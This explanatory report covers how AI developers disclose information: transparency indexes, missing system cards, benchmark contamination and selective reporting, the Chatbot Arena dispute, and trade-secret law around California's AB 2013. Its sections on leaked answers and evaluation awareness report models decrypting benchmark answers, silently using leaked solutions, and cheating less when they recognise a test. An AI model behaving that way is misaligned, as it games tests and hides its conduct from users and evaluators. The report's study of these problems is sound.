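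Some companies gave reasons for leaving questions unanswered. Anthropic gave the same reason for 27 of the 100 questions: the information is proprietary, and withholding it protects the company's competitive position. Google's reasons varied with the subject. It said that attackers could use details of training data to plant harmful material, that total costs are confidential business information, and that there is no standard way to measure environmental impact. It also argued that competitors or attackers could work out its methods by combining the amount of computing power with the model's size and design.

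Wan and colleagues are not convinced that outside pressures explain why companies disclose so little, because every company faces those pressures and IBM still earned all 34 points for the questions on what went into its model. IBM's score is good evidence that such disclosure is possible, but weaker evidence that it does little commercial harm, because IBM's model cost only about $10 million to build and probably contains fewer methods that a leading competitor would want to copy.

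The security argument for withholding information also has limits. Eight companies described how they protect their models' weights from theft, including Anthropic and Google, which had both cited security as a reason for not answering other questions.

### Why companies that sell to businesses disclose more

Of the 13 companies, the four that sell their models mainly to other businesses (AI21 Labs, Amazon, IBM and Writer) average 68 points. The seven that serve both businesses and consumers average 30, and Meta and Midjourney, which mainly serve consumers, average 23. The gap is widest on data and computing power, where the first group earns around five times as many points as the rest.

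Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask developers for more information because they take on some of the model's risks when they build it into a product. A bank that could be sued over its chatbot wants to know whether the developer trained the model on pirated books, while someone planning a holiday with a chatbot has little use for that information. IBM advertises its models on these grounds and warns that some others were trained on pirated data.

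All four business sellers wrote their own reports, which raises scores, but this can't fully explain their results, because the three other companies that did so, Google, Meta and OpenAI, average only 36. Still, four companies are a small sample. Amazon scored only 39, and one company that refused to take part saw its business customers as a reason to refuse.

Companies that publish their models' weights do not always disclose more than those that don't. The five companies with open-weights models average 50 points and the other eight average 35, but IBM and AI21 Labs account for the whole gap. The other three, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, have better-known open models but average 30.

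### What a point is worth

The researchers score what a company has stated. They do not have access to its training data or internal test records, so a false answer can earn the same point as a true one. A company also earns the same credit for publishing how often its safeguards fail, whether they fail in 4% of attacks or 40%. The score measures openness, so users would be mistaken to treat it as a measure of reliability.

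Every question also counts equally, however useful the answer is to the reader. A company gets one point for disclosing how much water it used in training and one point for disclosing the results of its risk tests. A clinic choosing an assistant might need only five of the 100 answers, and a company that scored 40 could have published all five.

Some useful disclosures earn no points because no question covers them. Wan and colleagues mention that OpenAI publishes considerably more than Anthropic about its products' effects on users' mental health, although Anthropic's total score is 11 points higher.

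### Promises to the White House

A company's rank also depends on what the researchers decide to count. In 2023 the American government persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments on subjects such as red teaming, security and marking AI-made images, and Apple joined them in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

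Companies scored an average of 53% on the commitments. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. IBM, which would top the transparency index a year later, scored 53%. The commitments include very little about data or computing power, subjects on which IBM is unusually open and OpenAI is unusually closed.

All 16 companies described what their models could do. Even OpenAI did not publish enough about its main model's limitations and appropriate uses to earn those two points. Both are items on Singapore's food label. The lowest average score, 17%, was for protecting model weights from theft, where 11 companies scored zero.

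A score of zero does not prove that a company broke a commitment. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a company could have kept the others without disclosing it. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, because the government set up no way to monitor them or tell the public how companies were carrying them out.

### What companies report after release

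The Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) examines what developers disclose once people are using their models. The non-profit, which brings together companies, academics and campaign groups, reviewed more than 150 documents from or about 13 organisations. According to Lucy Smith (2026), in *Report on foundation model impacts released*, the 13 overlap with those in the index but include Microsoft and Cohere, which had declined to take part in the index, and leave out xAI and Midjourney.

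The best developers had made significant progress only in publishing information about how people use their models. They had made moderate progress in reporting incidents, and other developers had made limited progress. The public therefore knows more than before about what people use AI for and how it might affect jobs, but not about how often it causes harm. Developers report child sexual abuse material that users upload or generate, but the extent of other kinds of misuse remains unknown.

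According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), developers of leading models also "rarely report results on responsible AI benchmarks", which test qualities such as fairness and privacy.

### Models released before their system cards, or without them

The system card is the best-established form of voluntary disclosure, and several companies have promised governments that they would publish one for each important model. Since 2025, some have released models before publishing the card or without ever publishing one.

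Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, calling it its most capable model yet. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that a spokesperson called the model card "forthcoming" on 2 April, but that it had still not appeared a week later. Google had promised the White House that it would produce safety reports on all major new models more powerful than any then available. The card came out weeks after the launch, and a governance expert called it "meager". In August, British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind, the division that makes Gemini, of a breach of trust over the delay. The company told Fortune (2025) that it stood by its testing and reporting, and that outside testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute, had checked the model. In April, it had not answered Nolan and Kahn's question about whether it had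 submitted the model to the institute.

Other cases differ in how much was missing:

- OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that writes long reports, early in 2025 and published its card weeks later.
- In April 2025 it released GPT-4.1 and said there would be no safety report, because the model was "not a frontier model".
- xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a card, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noted.
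- A year later the company, by then called SpaceXAI, launched Grok 4.5 without one, according to Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, an article on a trade news site. But SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* exists, so at worst the card was late.

GPT-5.4 Pro is a harder case. OpenAI released it on the same day in March 2026 as GPT-5.4 Thinking, but published a card only for Thinking, the cheaper of the two. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, Mahajan and a co-author (2026) first presented this as the release of the world's best model without published safety tests. They later added a correction, noting that Pro is probably the same model with extra software that has it attempt a task several times and picks the best answer, and that OpenAI appears to hold that tests of the underlying model cover both.

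This is a reasonable position, but OpenAI has not always relied on it. In the card for the earlier GPT-5, the company explained that it had tested the Pro version separately on biology, because repeated attempts can raise performance and the model was already close to a danger threshold. Outsiders cannot tell whether it ran the same tests on GPT-5.4 Pro and withheld the results, or did not run them.

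Several of the companies' explanations depend on what counts as a new model. Google planned a full safety report only "once per model family", according to Fortune. OpenAI did not document a model that it considered less advanced, and treated another as a version of one it had already documented. The White House commitments covered only models more powerful than those already on the market, which gave the companies latitude to do this. However, a deployer buys a particular version, and a version fine-tuned for programming can behave differently from the original.

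These cases are still exceptions among the largest American developers. By late 2026, those developers had published enough model cards for Free Systems' website *Model Cards* to present them as a set of trading cards that readers can compare. The site also shows the gaps in each company's reporting.

### How this compares with the theory

Companies clearly disclose less than the unravelling argument implies they should, which is nearly everything they can publish at little expense. Economists offer two explanations for this silence. Verrecchia's, that disclosure can harm the company, fits the choice of subjects quite well. Companies say least about data and computing power, the subjects from which a competitor could learn most, and say a lot about terms of use, which are of almost no use to a competitor.

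It also helps to explain which companies are silent. Writer's model cost only $7–8 million, so Writer, like IBM, has less to lose by disclosing than OpenAI or Anthropic. On the questions about what went into their models, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three points, and Midjourney and Mistral earned none. The silent group therefore includes both leading and weaker developers, which can happen when the best developers have the most to lose.

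Reluctance to help competitors does not explain why 12 companies publish ability tests and only four publish risk tests, since one kind of result is hardly more useful to a competitor than the other. Wan and colleagues offer a different reason, that reporting a risk may make it easier for injured customers to sue the company. Dye's explanation, that customers may not know whether a company has run a test, also fits, and the uncertainty over GPT-5.4 Pro is an example. But the index does not measure how safe the models are, so it cannot show whether the companies that publish no risk tests are the ones with bad results.

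Neither explanation accounts for what happened in 2024, when companies published answers to a sixth of the questions for the first time because a group of academics sent them a form. The companies cannot have had much to lose by disclosing those facts. Perhaps nobody had asked before, or perhaps the form made it easier to notice when a company didn't answer. But the share of companies that agreed to fill in the form fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

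## Can users rely on the test results that developers publish?

A published test result can be accurate and still mislead readers. Most large developers publish results of ability tests, but a figure such as Tern's 88% on a general-knowledge benchmark means little until the reader knows how the developer obtained it. Even a well-documented score can overstate a model's ability, because the answers may have leaked into the training data, the developer may have chosen the best of several results, or the model may behave differently outside the test.

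### What a reader needs to know about a score

Test makers correct and extend their benchmarks, so the reader needs to know which version the developer used. The prompts and tools matter too, since a model that can search the web will answer questions it would get wrong from memory. A comparison table can mix results that differ in these ways. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, generally takes its figures for competitors' models from the competitors' own publications or public leaderboards.

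The number of attempts can greatly change a score. A model that solves a task 30% of the time will solve it at least once in ten independent attempts 97% of the time. The same applies to safety tests. Tern's red team got forbidden answers in 4% of attempts, but an attacker who tries 50 times, with the same chance each time, has an 87% chance of getting at least one.

A score also needs a margin of error. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the 95% margin is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Tern's 67% in Malay would have a margin of 6.5 points on a test of 200 questions and 2.1 points on a test of 2,000. On the shorter test, a competitor's 71% would be weak evidence that its model was better. The formula accounts only for chance in the choice of questions, so a wrong answer key or a badly worded prompt can add error.

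Finally, the tested model may not be the one on sale. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable, the public version, has stricter safeguards. These can block a flagged request or pass the conversation to a less capable model. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) points out that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench because its cybersecurity safeguards interrupted unrelated tasks. Anthropic published both scores and explained the gap in a footnote. After Anthropic brought back the earlier Fable 5 in July, users complained that the model had become worse, and it took an outside benchmarking firm to discover that the safeguards were passing the hardest tasks to an older model.

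The version matters just as much in safety tests. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested several variants of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release and described the results in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). An early variant, which lacked the separate programs that screen conversations, rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening. All variants with the full safeguards of the public product refused them. An accurate refusal rate for either kind of variant would therefore be misleading about the other.

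### When the answers have leaked

If a benchmark's questions and answers are on the web, a developer may collect them with the rest of its training data. The model can then reproduce answers it could not have worked out. If a fifth of the questions have leaked, and the model gets all of those right but only 60% of the others, its score will be 68%, which is eight points too high. The developer can search its training data for the questions, but outsiders usually cannot, and no company in the transparency index adequately reported the overlap. Outsiders can, however, write new questions of the same difficulty and see whether the score falls.

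A model with web access can also find the answers during the test. The BrowseComp benchmark tests whether models can find information that is hard to locate online, but its answers have leaked through academic papers, blog posts and discussions on the programming site GitHub. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified the benchmark and decrypted its answers. Encrypting the answers therefore gives little protection if the model can obtain the key.

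Someone who reads only a model's final answer may not notice this. Anthropic also gave its models programming tasks whose solutions were already in the files, such as in a newer release of the same software. Mythos 5.1 used a leaked answer without telling the user 70.1% of the time. An ordinary benchmark would have counted those tasks as solved.

### Choosing which results to publish

A developer can mislead users with correct scores by publishing only the favorable ones. If two models are equally good and their developers run the same 20 benchmarks, chance will put each model ahead on about ten. Each developer can then publish only the benchmarks on which its model did better. A fixed list of tests, as on a standard label, prevents this. Developers do publish some unfavorable results without such a list. For example, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than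 other recent Claude models.

Selection can also happen within a single benchmark. Before a release, a developer usually has several variants of a model, each fine-tuned slightly differently. Suppose it tests ten variants that all have a true score of 70, and each measured score has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the developer publishes only the highest score, that score will be about 77.7 on average, or 7.7 points too high, because the highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean.

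| Equally good variants tested | Average excess in the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 2.8 points |
| 5 | 5.8 points |
| 10 | 7.7 points |
| 27 | 10.0 points |
| 50 | 11.2 points |

In practice the variants differ in quality, so some of the gain is real. If the standard deviation is 3 points for their true scores and 4 points for the random error, the measured scores again have a standard deviation of 5, and the best of ten again scores 7.7 points above the average. But only 9/25 of that lead, or 2.8 points, reflects better quality. The other 4.9 points would disappear if the developer tested the winner again on new questions. A reader who sees only the winning score cannot make this correction without knowing how many variants the developer tried.

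### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

This kind of selection caused a public argument in 2025 about Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that began at the University of California, Berkeley. Users type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and choose the better one. The operators turn these votes into scores, much like chess ratings. A lead of 100 points means users prefer the higher-rated model about 64% of the time. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, noted that investors were using these scores to judge billions of dollars of investment.

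In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million of these comparisons, involving 243 models from 42 providers. They found that developers could test variants privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta had tested 27 variants shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had tested ten in the first three months of 2025. The researchers found no private tests by academic laboratories and concluded that only some providers knew they could test privately. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

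Researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to see how much luck affected the scores. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

In its published response, Arena denied favouring anyone. It said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any provider could submit as many variants as its capacity allowed. It pointed out that the scores of the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so they gave no evidence of a real difference. It also rejected the estimate that private testing could add 100 points. It calculated that a developer testing 50 variants would gain about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this advantage would shrink towards zero as users cast new votes on the released model.

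Arena is probably right about the size of the effect. The larger estimate came from a simulation whose result depends on the assumed spread of the variants' scores, and Singh and colleagues give two figures that are hard to reconcile: about 100 points for 10 variants and about 50 for 20. But the overlapping margins of error do not refute their main objection, because a developer that publishes the best of many scores benefits from this random variation. Users prefer a model with an 11-point advantage only 51.6% of the time, a difference hardly anyone would notice. That advantage can still move the model up several places when four others fit into a gap of 17 points.

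Singh and colleagues also found that providers of proprietary models received more of the users' requests, which they could use for training. In an experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, and its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The same training brought little improvement on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters. The experiment shows that a developer can improve a score considerably by training on similar questions, but not that a model would gain as much on the leaderboard itself.

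Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to limit each provider to perhaps three variants at a time. If a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, Arena instead planned to mark the score as "provisional" until users had cast 2,000 new votes. This is a reasonable remedy for a leaderboard, where new votes can correct a lucky score, but an ordinary benchmark has a fixed set of questions, so a lucky score stays in the system card.

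### When a model recognises the test

A safety score is useful only if it predicts what the model will do in ordinary use. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call "evaluation awareness". Sometimes this appears in the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but sometimes researchers can find it only by decoding the model's internal activity.

In an example Anthropic describes from an early version of Mythos 5.1, a simulated user became heavily dependent on the model over a conversation that lasted many months, and the model kept directing the user back to other people and to a therapist. Nobody had mentioned a test, but the decoding tool described the model's internal state at one point as a "reward-model scoring example". Evaluation awareness does not always make the behaviour look better. In other simulations, the tool indicated that the model took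 the situation to be a fake test of whether it would refuse, and the model still complied.

Models' awareness of being tested seems to be increasing. Anthropic reported that this awareness had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts from its automated behaviour tests of Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites these figures and objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within a few months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026). They include Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which the laboratory Neo Research tested, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*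 (Constantin, 2026).

A few experiments have measured how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. In one, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a honeypot, a task built to tempt the model into cheating. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the task began with a line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 rarely cheated on most other honeypots, but it cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flaw it could exploit. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds, a low cheating rate on honeypots partly measures how well a model recognises them as tests.

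OpenAI's researchers found an error in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. During each long task, the model met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use, and the gap was largest for those that most often misstated what the test was for.

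Hsu and Arnesen then told the models that they were being tested, which made no significant difference. Telling them the test's purpose shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. This may explain why peralice's single line had such a large effect on Fable 5.2, since it also revealed that the test was about behaviour. A published safety score can therefore be too low as well as too high, and readers cannot correct it without knowing which error is larger.

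One remedy is to make tests more like real work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes forecasts of misbehaviour from a simulation based on the company's own use of its coding agent.

### Whether the results support the conclusion

Developers use their test results to argue that a model is safe enough to release, but a reader may accept the results and still reject the argument. In a biology exercise for Mythos 5.2, 13 of the 16 participants in one scenario said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without it would take 15 working days, while their estimate for work done with an earlier model was 8.4 days. However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached its second biological danger threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz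 (2026) agreed but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what result would have changed its mind.

Without such a limit, a developer can explain away a bad result after seeing it. In a test of running influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher level of risk. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy to show differences between models and because its targets were simulated people. Both are good reasons to doubt the test, but the use of simulated people would also be a reason to doubt a reassuring result.

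Two proposals would make such arguments easier to check. *EvalCards* (2025) reviews the literature on gaps in test reports and proposes a standard format. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) covers tests of chemical and biological risk and asks developers to report how they tried to get the best performance out of the model, how it performed and how they interpreted the result.

### Publishing the questions or keeping them secret

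If a test maker publishes its questions, anyone can repeat the test, look for mistakes in the answer key and judge whether the questions resemble their own work. But the questions may then enter the training data of later models, which would make those models' scores less reliable. Test makers can limit this problem in several ways, each with a drawback.

A common compromise is to publish a sample of the questions and keep the rest private. Readers can then see what kind of test it is. If both parts are equally difficult, a much higher score on the public part suggests that its questions leaked into the model's training data. However, developers may report only the score on the public part, as Anthropic did for a test of factual knowledge and one of honesty under pressure. Outsiders can repeat these tests, but the public questions are also the most likely to have leaked.

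A fully private test gives better protection, but readers have to trust its owner that the questions are fair and the marking is correct. The questions may also not stay private, because many models run only on the developer's computers and the tester has to send the questions there. Singh and colleagues note that a developer that connects its own model to Chatbot Arena can collect all the requests that users send to that model. The tester therefore needs either a promise from the developer not to keep the questions or a way to run the model elsewhere.

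The third option is to have a trusted organisation hold the questions or check the test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends this for details that would be dangerous to publish. The developer gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and includes that body's statement in its report. The public then sees the body's judgement instead of the evidence, and the value of that judgement depends on the body's independence. A test can also become less reliable with repeated use. After SecureBio reported how rarely the early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused, OpenAI supplied an updated one that refused every request in the same test. The update may have improved refusals in general, but only new questions could show that the improvement was not limited to those requests.

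In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, Cam (2026) suggests that developers remove descriptions of specific tests from the training data of potentially dangerous models. People could still read about the tests, but the models would know less about them. Cam admits that the case so far rests mostly on intuition and conceptual argument. The method also would not stop a model from finding a test on the web, as Claude Opus 4.6 did.

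A deployer can avoid many of these problems by running a small test of its own. The housing office could take 100 unpublished letters, remove the names and have its staff mark the model's drafts. The letters are unlikely to be in any training data, and the developer cannot choose which result the office sees. If 80 of the drafts are acceptable, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, which is small enough to rule out a bad model but not to choose between two similar ones.

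## What does commercial secrecy protect, and how far does the law protect it?

Deployers can test how well a finished model works, but these tests do not show how the developer made it. Developers guard that information most closely, usually arguing that rivals could copy it. The strength of this argument depends on which fact they would have to disclose and in how much detail.

### What a rival could do with each secret

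| What developers withhold | How a rival could use it |
|---|---|
| Sources and mixture of training data | Obtain the sources it lacks and copy the proportions, without paying for the trial runs that found them |
| Methods for cleaning data | Get a better model out of data it already has |
| Architecture (the model's size and internal design) | Skip designs that do not work, and estimate what the model costs to run |
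| Training methods | Copy the order of the training stages and the rules for rewarding good answers |
| Computing power | Estimate how much it must spend to catch up |
| Unreleased results | Avoid experiments that have already failed, and time its own launches |
| The model's reasoning text | Train its own model on it |

In January 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI asked a federal court to block a Californian law on training data, arguing that disclosure would help its rivals. *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) gives the example of a model for legal work. Many developers would collect judgments from court websites, but one that also used a less obvious source, such as the legal website Justia, or gathered briefs on common legal questions, might end up with a better model. If it named those sources, rivals would get them too. xAI also argued that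 rivals could use the size of its datasets to find gaps in their own, and could tell from its cleaning methods which data it values most.

The argument for keeping a data source secret is strongest when anyone could buy or copy the data but few have thought to, and weaker when only one company controls it. For example, xAI trains on posts from X, the social network it owns, and a rival that learned this could not easily get the same posts.

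Separate facts can also reveal more when combined. Training an ordinary language model takes about 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, this gives about 3.15 × 10²³ operations. A developer that publishes any two of these three figures has in effect published the third. This supports Google's argument to the transparency index about combining such facts. But the amount of data does not reveal the more valuable secret of which data the developer used.

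### GPT-4 and the end of open recipes

When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, it published the model's size, its number of layers and the make-up of its training data: about 60% filtered web pages, 22% pages that Reddit users had linked to, 16% books and 3% Wikipedia. Its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 included none of this. OpenAI wrote that it was withholding the architecture, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method because of both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models.

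The report did include many test results and a long system card on risks. OpenAI therefore disclosed more about what its model could do than about how the company had made it, as most of the industry later did. Two months after the report, Google withheld the size and architecture of PaLM 2, although it had published both for the first PaLM a year earlier.

OpenAI's decision is hard to assess because the company did not say which of its two reasons applied to each fact it withheld. A competitor could learn something from the number of parameters, for example, but it would hardly help a criminal. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition, though he expected that to change. The company also planned to give more technical details to outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific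 value of openness.

### Why developers hide a model's reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning at length before they answer. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users only a summary of this text. One reason it gave was competitive advantage. Another was that it wanted to monitor the raw text for signs of misbehaviour. It wanted the text to reflect the model's reasoning faithfully, so it did not want to train the model to make the text presentable, and it did not want to show users the raw text without that training.

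Two projects in January 2025 showed how useful a model's reasoning text is to a rival. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, and used it to produce most of about 800,000 examples. It fine-tuned smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on these examples, which made them much better at mathematics. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an Alibaba model on only 1,000 questions, with reasoning text from a Google model. The fine-tuned model beat an early version of o1 on competition mathematics by up to 27%. The Alibaba model was already good at mathematics, so the 1,000 examples probably brought out an ability more than they created one. In May 2025 Google also began showing summaries instead of the raw reasoning of its Gemini models.

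The case for secrecy is stronger here than in most cases, because a rival can train on the text directly but would need to do further work to benefit from a description of training data. However, when the text is hidden, users lose a way to see where an answer went wrong, and outside researchers lose one of the few signs that a model has recognised a test.

### The case for secrecy, and a reply

Secrecy can make it profitable to do research that would otherwise not happen. Suppose a developer can spend $80 million on research that would put it six months ahead of its rivals, and each month of lead earns it $20 million. The research would earn $120 million, so it is worth doing. If a disclosure rule let rivals catch up in three months, the research would earn only $60 million and the developer would not do it. If the rule shortened the lead by only a week, the research would still earn about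 $115 million.

In many industries a company can publish an invention and rely on a patent, but patents work poorly for training methods. The US patent office normally publishes an application 18 months after filing, and by then the developer may have replaced the model several times. The Supreme Court's 2014 ruling in *Alice v. CLS Bank* also made it harder to patent methods that amount to abstract calculation. And patent owners can rarely tell whether a rival is using their method inside its own data centre.

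Employees also carry knowledge from one company to another, and California, where many AI companies are based, enforces almost no contracts that forbid people to work for a competitor. A company can sue if a former employee takes trade secrets, but it may not win. A federal judge dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI over former xAI employees for good in June 2026, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its confidential information. Such cases give developers a reason to guard their secrets more tightly, but they also suggest that competitors may learn a good deal without reading published documents.

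Bommasani and colleagues, in their report to California's governor, accept that disclosure can conflict with commercial interests but argue that much useful disclosure would currently do those interests little harm. The transparency index supports this argument, since companies published many new facts for its 2024 edition with no obvious harm to themselves. The argument is convincing for test results and energy use, but much less so for the exact mixture of training data. It will also weaken once developers have published the less sensitive facts, because disclosing the rest will harm them more.

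### What counts as a trade secret

California's law and the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protect information as a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret and it is valuable because others do not know it. xAI describes many such steps, including having employees sign confidentiality clauses, limiting access to each dataset by role and time, and running simulated security breaches.

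Showing that a fact is valuable because it is secret can be harder. In *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Hattingh (2026) notes that companies can more easily claim "nuts and bolts" information, such as a particular recipe, as a trade secret than general facts, which reveal less. A new combination of public facts can also qualify, so a list of well-known websites could be a trade secret if the selection and proportions were original.

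The protection has limits even for real secrets. The law allows a competitor to discover the same method independently or work it out by studying the product. The government can also, within constitutional limits, require companies to disclose certain facts as a condition of selling in its market.

### When forced disclosure becomes a taking

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets. Monsanto had to submit safety data to the Environmental Protection Agency to sell its pesticides. It objected when Congress allowed the agency to disclose the data and to use them when considering other companies' applications.

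The court's answer depended on when Monsanto had submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978 the law promised confidentiality for data that a company marked as trade secrets, so the government could owe compensation for disclosing data submitted in those years. The court found no taking for data submitted before 1972, when the law made no such promise, or after 1978, when Monsanto submitted data knowing that the agency might disclose them.

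To decide whether a regulation amounts to a taking, courts usually weigh three factors from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), a case about a plan to build an office tower above Grand Central Terminal:

- how much economic harm the regulation does to the owner;
- how far it upsets reasonable expectations on which the owner had invested;
- the character of the government's action, including its public purpose.

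The owners of the station lost, but tobacco companies won under the same test in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). Massachusetts had required them to report each brand's added ingredients in order of quantity, and the state could publish the lists if this might reduce risks to health. A federal appeals court held that publishing them would be a taking. It called the economic impact "potentially tremendous", because the lists would make it much easier to reverse engineer the companies' recipes. The court added that a state should have to show "more than a possible beneficial effect" to destroy valuable trade secrets.

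The First Circuit's ruling against Massachusetts's tobacco disclosure law is the most useful precedent for an AI developer resisting disclosure, because the court struck down the law despite its public health purpose. But Massachusetts required a detailed ingredient list for every brand. A statement that a model was trained on web pages, books and code is closer to a statement that a cigarette contains tobacco and flavourings. First Circuit decisions also do not bind federal courts in California.

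### The twelve topics of AB 2013

The governor of California signed Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) in September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of the training data for generative models released since the start of 2022 and available to Californians. The summary must cover at least 12 topics. The table is based on the list in PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) and uses an invented model, Tern, to show how much the level of detail matters.

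| Topic | A general answer for Tern | A detail that could help a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Public web pages, licensed news archives, open code | The name of a little-known archive |
| How the datasets serve the model's purpose | News text improves office writing | The measured gain from each dataset |
| Number of data points | Trillions of tokens | The exact share of each source |
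| Types of data points | Text and code | The labels that staff gave each document |
| Copyright or other protection, or public domain | Some material is under copyright | Little beyond the sources themselves |
| Whether the developer bought or licensed data | It licensed the news archives | Prices and terms |
| Personal information | Yes, because web pages contain names | Little |
| Aggregate consumer information | No | Little |
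| Cleaning and other processing | Removal of duplicates and adult sites | The rule for deciding which pages to keep |
| Period of collection | Up to January 2026 | The date of each new collection |
| Dates of first use | 2025 | The order in which training introduced the datasets |
| Synthetic data | Yes | The instructions for generating them |

The general answers contain no obvious secrets, but several of the details would probably qualify as trade secrets. The law exempts models used solely for security or for operating aircraft, and models made for national security. It has no exemption for trade secrets, unlike California's later frontier AI law.

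California's AB 2013 does not define how detailed a high-level summary must be. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general had issued no guidance by January 2026. The law has no enforcement provision of its own, so the attorney general would probably have to enforce it through California's general unfair competition law.

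### xAI's case against the law

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. The next day it posted a limited disclosure which, it says, reveals no trade secrets. On 16 January 2026 it asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped California from enforcing the law against it during the lawsuit. To get one, it had to show among other things that it was likely to win.

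The bolder of the two versions of its property claim was that publication destroys the owner's right to exclude others and is therefore a taking, so a court need not weigh the *Penn Central* factors. Hattingh knows of no case where anyone has won such a claim over trade secrets. The law does not transfer the secret to the state, and California can argue that a company accepts disclosure as a condition of selling there. That argument is weak for models a company had already released, because the company can no longer choose to stay out of the market.

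xAI also argued that all three factors favour it. It says that rivals could replicate its models, that it began investing in early 2023, before the bill existed, and that the law benefits competitors instead of consumers.

The *Monsanto* ruling offers a way to judge the argument about expectations. xAI knew of AB 2013 when it released Grok-3 and Grok-4 in 2025, because the governor had already signed it. Its complaint of surprise is more reasonable for Grok-1, released in November 2023. But *Monsanto* depended on an explicit promise of confidentiality, and Hattingh points out that the law had no tradition of protecting summaries of AI training data. A training recipe from 2023 is also likely to be worth little to a competitor now, so disclosure should do the least harm for the older models, where xAI's complaint is strongest.

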